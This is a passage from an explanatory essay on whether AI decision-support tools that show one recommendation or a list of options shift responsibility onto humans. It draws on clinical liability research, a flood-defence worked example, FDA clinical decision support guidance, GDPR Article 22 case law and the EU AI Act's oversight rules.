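Supporters of presenting several options argue that this puts responsibility where authority already lies. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, object to systems that recommend one treatment and leave the clinician to accept it or start again without help. The clinician may not know how the system reached its answer or which patients it serves badly, but is still likely to be held liable. The "liability sink" of the title is someone who absorbs legal responsibility as a heat sink absorbs heat.

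Lawton and colleagues prefer systems that predict the effects of each treatment without recommending one. For a patient with diabetes, the screen might show how each option would change blood test results and the risk of a heart attack, and the clinician and patient would then discuss what to do. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians should feel more comfortable accepting liability for a decision that they understand and control, but they present no experiment testing this. The developer would remain responsible for defective information.

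They also point out that many clinicians blame themselves after an error even when the organisation is at fault. Some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the mistake can help them recover, but this is difficult if nobody can tell why the AI made it. A clinician who compared several treatments could at least go back over their own part of the decision.

The opposing worry is that a list of options gives people the appearance of control and the blame that goes with it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people with limited control over an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failures. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

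One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No gauge in the control room directly showed some of the water levels the operators needed, and the reading they relied on misled them into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Early news reports blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but argues that blame should also have gone to the control room's designers and to the managers who had ignored repeated problems with the plant's filters.

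People choosing from an incomplete list of options can reason well about everything they see and still make the wrong decision, a little like operators in a control room with a missing gauge. The comparison is limited because the operators had to act within minutes, whereas a council can usually ask for more information.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (2023) argues that if clinicians bear all the liability, software companies have no incentive to make their systems work better than profit requires. If offering a list of options let companies avoid liability, they could sell lists they had barely checked.

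Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue that clinicians must own treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes at diagnosis. In an October 2026 commentary, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they write that treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Good care often departs from the technically correct answer, they argue, and someone has to be accountable when it does. They think clinicians own a decision only if they have thought it through themselves and have something to lose if it goes badly.

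That condition rules out some of what hospitals might call ownership. A doctor who signs 200 recommendations a day has a stake in the results but hardly reasons about the recommendations. Parsons and Rodman also expect people who must answer for a result to weigh the options more carefully. But a doctor with a personal stake may also weigh the risk of a lawsuit, and the experiments on blame suggest that agreeing with the AI lowers that risk.

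### The plan that nobody listed

Suppose the council's option appraisal shows the wall, the wetlands and relocation, but leaves out the tidal barrier, which would cost the town £90 million if the sea rises a little and £30 million if it rises a lot. The chance of a high rise is 50%, so the expected costs are:

| | Expected cost, £ million | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 60 | No |
| Wetlands | 62.5 | Yes |
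| Relocation | 68.5 | Yes |
| Wall | 70 | Yes |

The council chooses the wetlands, the cheapest plan it can see. The sea then rises a lot, and the town pays £70 million when the barrier would have cost £30 million.

Most of the £40 million that residents may accuse the council of wasting is down to bad luck. If the sea had risen only a little, the wetlands would have been £35 million cheaper than the barrier. Given what anyone could have known at the time, leaving out the barrier cost the town an expected £2.5 million.

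If responsibility should follow authority, the council was responsible, because it had the final decision and could have asked for more plans. Elish's argument suggests that the council had little control over the error that mattered. Both views are partly right, because drawing up the list and choosing from it are separate tasks. The council's task was to choose, and it chose correctly. If it had chosen the wall, the expected cost would have been £10 million more than the barrier's, with £7.5 million of the difference due to the council's choice and £2.5 million due to the incomplete list.

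Suppose the system had recommended only restoring the wetlands, and the council had agreed. The town would have had the same plan and the same loss, but the system would have both searched for plans and chosen one. Showing the council three plans gives it real responsibility for the choice but no more control over the search, although someone reading in the minutes that it "considered three options" could easily think otherwise.

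The council may still share responsibility for the missing plan if it should have noticed the gap. An engineer in a tidal town probably knows that barriers exist, and the council had months to ask. A doctor with two minutes to choose from a list of drugs is less able to spot an omission, but should still notice if the standard treatment is missing. Parsons and Rodman's condition also helps here, because the council could reason about the three plans it was given but not about one it had no realistic way of knowing about.

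Responsibility also depends on why the barrier was missing. If the council had told the system to exclude any plan that needs national approval, the council would be largely responsible for the omission. If the developer had set a hidden limit on building costs, or had presented the page as showing every workable plan, the developer would bear more of the responsibility. A manager who gave the engineer only one afternoon to check the appraisal might also be at fault. Several people can be responsible for the same omission, and blaming one of them doesn't excuse the others.

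A list of rejected plans would make this fairer. If it showed that the barrier was rejected as "over the building cost limit", the council would deserve more of the blame for not questioning the limit. But a developer could abuse this by attaching 500 rejected plans that nobody has time to read. Disclosure should therefore shift responsibility to the council only if the council had a realistic chance to use it.

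## How does the law treat the two formats?

Software that names one treatment can fall under different rules from software that lists three. In American law, the number of options has helped determine whether clinical software counts as a medical device. European law on automated decisions depends less on how many options the screen shows than on what people do with them.

### When is clinical software a medical device?

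The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision support software out of the legal definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
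2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

Software that fails any one of these is a device, and the FDA can require the company to get permission before selling it.

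Software that fails another criterion is still a device, even if it offers a list of options. For example, a program that examines an image of an abnormality and ranks the possible diagnoses fails the first criterion. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is also a device.

### The 2022 rule on single answers

The third criterion doesn't mention the number of options, so the FDA had to decide what counts as "supporting or providing recommendations". In a 2019 draft, it asked whether software "drives" or "informs" care, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022).

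The FDA dropped that test in the final version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). Under the new test, software failed the third criterion if it gave a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A list of options passed, even if the software ranked them. One of the FDA's examples was a program that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) from a patient's report and gives the doctor a prioritised list of treatments. A program that named only one treatment would fail. So would one that gave a patient's risk of a disease as a score, because the FDA counted a score as a specific output.

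The FDA's reason was automation bias, in that people may be more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information than if the software gives them a list of options or complete information. The experiments support only part of this argument, because they mostly compared a recommendation with no recommendation, not with a list. In Benk and Miller's word puzzle, showing alternatives beside a recommendation did not cancel the recommendation's influence. A ranked list of treatments is quite similar, because the doctor can see which one the software puts first.

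Critics argued that the rule forced developers to "engineer artificial choice", in the words of *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026). For example, if the guidelines clearly favour drug A for a patient and drug B is worse in every way, a developer could add B to the screen just to stay outside the device rules. The doctor would have more to read and might occasionally choose B. Senator Bill Cassidy objected that the FDA had imposed limits that were not in the statute. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb was among those who worried that developers would deliberately limit their products to avoid regulation, according to *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026).

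The best defence of the old rule is that developers can be wrong about drug A. Seeing both drugs reminds the doctor that there is a choice, and the doctor may know something about the patient that makes drug B better. But showing both drugs helps only if B is a serious alternative, which the rule did not require.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected version on January 29. A specific output still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other criteria. The software is still legally a device under this policy of enforcement discretion.

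These are some of the FDA's examples, assuming that a health care professional uses the software and can review the basis for its output:

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Gives a prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation | Not a device |
| Names one antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics | Device, but no enforcement |
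| Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Regulated device |
| Suggests possible diagnoses, or only one if the others are highly improbable | Device, but no enforcement |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Device, but no enforcement |
| Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury | Regulated device |

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it unclear why the FDA didn't simply decide that such software meets the third criterion. That decision would have left developers in much the same position, except that under the current policy the FDA can withdraw its discretion at any time. Danzis and Dworkin warn companies to consider whether the policy will last from one administration to the next.

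Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who announced the policy, resigned in May 2026. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that his temporary successor then resigned, effective December 4, and that Sara Brenner was next in line as acting commissioner.

Opponents might also challenge the guidance in court. The FDA issued it without first inviting public comment, which its own rules generally require for major changes, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) points out.

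### Who decides that only one option is appropriate?

The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", and National Law Review notes that the agency doesn't say how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. The example about diagnoses comes closest to a test. It allows a single answer when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but it gives no figure for how improbable they must be.

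Probability alone would be a poor criterion anyway. Suppose a program gives a patient with chest pain a 96% chance of an infection and a 4% chance of a blood clot in the lungs. The clot is unlikely but could be fatal. If missing a clot is 50 times as bad as testing for one unnecessarily, the doctor should test whenever the chance of a clot is above about 2%. If the screen showed only the infection, the doctor would not see the alternative that should prompt the test.

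Judging whether a treatment is appropriate is even harder, because people can disagree about that even when they agree on every probability. One of the FDA's examples of software not subject to enforcement creates a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, based partly on the patient's preferences. If preferences matter, there may be several appropriate plans, and the software can identify the right one only if someone has recorded the preferences correctly.

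Other examples don't fit the condition. The FDA also intends to leave alone a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble, although a prediction is not an option a doctor could choose. Developers may therefore learn more by comparing their products with the examples than by trying to apply the words "clinically appropriate".

In practice, the developer judges first, often with a model that may be confidently wrong, as the AI often was in Cohen and colleagues' logic experiment. A developer could test for this by counting how often the software did not show the diagnosis that was later confirmed.

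Gonzalez and Newberger generally think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and suggested diagnoses could endanger patients if they aren't properly validated.

### Why urgent decisions still fail

Under the 2022 guidance, software for urgent decisions failed both the third and fourth criteria. The January 6 version removed most references to urgency from the third criterion but left one, which National Law Review said was probably an oversight. The FDA deleted that reference on January 29.

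This made little practical difference, because urgent software still fails the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that a professional with an urgent decision to make is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also moved its discussion of automation bias to this criterion and kept the claim that urgency makes the bias worse. It dropped the claim that a single answer is riskier than a list. (Its examples still describe some urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".)

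One example is a program that uses a radiologist's findings to advise whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major hospital. Another sounds an alarm when a patient's records suggest sepsis. The AI support in the trauma-care experiment would probably fail too, since clinicians had only about two minutes per case. Listing several treatments wouldn't help, because clinicians would have more to check in the same time.

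The rule still allows AI in emergencies, but it lets the FDA examine the software in advance when the doctor will have no time to check its advice. This division of labour is sensible, but the boundary is vague. A program that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours is a regulated device, while the FDA doesn't enforce its rules against one that predicts "future" heart trouble. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA doesn't say where it draws the line between the two.

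### A list also needs reasons

Software can fail the fourth criterion even when the doctor has plenty of time and the screen shows several options. The FDA describes two programs that each rank treatments using a database of clinical studies. One, which ranks chemotherapy drugs, is not a device. It gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of how strong each study is, the reasons for the ranking, and the warnings on each drug's label, and it shows which studies best match the patient.

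The other program ranks treatments for depression. It doesn't provide the full reports, show which studies best match the patient, or give the warnings, so it is a device. The two displays have the same format, but only the first program lets the doctor find out why one treatment ranks above another.

Of the formats compared here, an option appraisal seems to fit this criterion best because it already includes effects, trade-offs and assumptions. But a 50-page appraisal could be too long to serve its purpose. In 2026, the FDA added that the information should not overload the user, and that the most relevant points should come first, with further detail available as needed.

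### Chatbots that change format

A chatbot can switch formats within a conversation. If a doctor asks for three possible treatments and then asks which is best, the first reply is a list and the second is a single recommendation. A rule based on the form of the output would treat the two replies differently.

The FDA has begun to consider this problem. On August 18, 2026, it announced a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper bases risk on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also suggests that outputs may lie on a continuum from "non-directive" to "action-directing", and that a chatbot could become more directive as a conversation goes on.

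A continuum describes chatbots better than two categories do, but companies would still need to know where regulation begins. The FDA's discussion paper does not specify that point or which generative AI functions count as devices. It is not binding and leaves the existing policy on decision support unchanged. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

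### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

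Under guidelines that European data protection authorities issued in 2018, a company cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how the score had been calculated, but SCHUFA would not give the details and said its clients made the actual decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led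 banks to refuse a loan.

The court wanted to close a gap in people's protection. The bank that made the final decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, said it had made no decision. Under the ruling, a company that supplies a score can't avoid Article 22 simply because someone else issues the refusal.

### Could a ranked list be a decision too?

The SCHUFA case concerned one score about one person, so it does not settle how courts should treat a ranked list. But the court's reasoning depends on how strongly the recipient relies on the output, and people can also rely strongly on a list.

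Suppose software ranks 500 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. The other 480 applicants lose their chance because of the ranking, without any human considering them, so for them it looks very much like an automated decision. If the recruiter studies the top 20 carefully and often prefers someone near the bottom of that group, the choice among those 20 looks like a human one. The same list could therefore count as an automated decision for some applicants and not for others.

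A list of options for one person raises a similar issue. A bank employee might see three responses to a loan application: approve it, approve a smaller loan, or refuse it. If employees nearly always pick the one the software lists first, the other two make very little difference. Under the SCHUFA test, the bank could not show that a human had decided just by pointing to the number of options.

In a later ruling, from February 2025, the Court of Justice considered what people can find out about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation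 resembles the contrastive explanations that Gajos and colleagues recommend, although it compares two sets of facts about a person instead of two possible actions.

Article 22 covers decisions about individuals, so it would not normally apply to a town's choice between a flood wall and wetlands. It could apply if the town later used software and residents' personal data to decide which households had to move. Having a councillor sign each order would not prevent this if the councillor simply followed the software.

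### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places special duties on high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- remain aware of automation bias
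- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

Article 14 mentions automation bias, particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, but it doesn't require these systems to show more than one option. A single recommendation could comply if the person had enough information to judge it and a practical way to reject it.

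Awareness and a power to override may not be enough. Warnings about a biased chatbot made no significant difference in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. People may also hesitate to override an AI, because mock jurors tend to judge doctors more harshly for wrongly rejecting its advice. The Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

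Systems in the areas that the Act lists as high-risk can be exempt from these duties if they don't materially influence the outcome of decisions, for example because they only do preparatory work. Offering a list instead of a recommendation would not exempt software that ranks job applicants by evaluating their personal data, because that is profiling, and listed systems that profile people always count as high-risk.

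None of these duties applies yet. They begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them.

### Form, time or influence?

The American and European rules examine different things:

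| Rule | What it examines | Does showing a list help the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's third criterion | The form of the output | Yes, although the FDA may not enforce the rule against a single answer |
| FDA's fourth criterion | Whether the professional has the time and information to review the advice | Not by itself |
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | How strongly the recipient relies on the output | Only if it makes people rely on the output less |
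| AI Act Article 14 | Whether people can understand, question and override the system | Not by itself |

The form of the output is the easiest to check before a product goes on sale, because an official can count the options on the screen. It is also the easiest to get round, because a developer can add an option that nobody would choose. The time available for a decision is harder to check, because a busy hospital may rush decisions with a program that its developer intended for unhurried use.

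Actual influence is closest to what matters, but nobody can measure it until people use the system. It can also vary between users. The same credit score might count as an automated decision if a bank always follows it, but not if the bank treats it as one fact among many. The agency that calculates the score may not know how a given bank uses it.

Even the bank's own records may not show how often the score changes the result. Suppose two banks each refuse 95% of applicants with low scores. At the first, loan officers would have refused 90% of them without seeing the score, so the score changed the result for about five in 100. At the second, officers would have refused only 40%, so the score changed the result for about 55 in 100. The banks could detect this difference only by having their officers decide a random sample of applications without the score.
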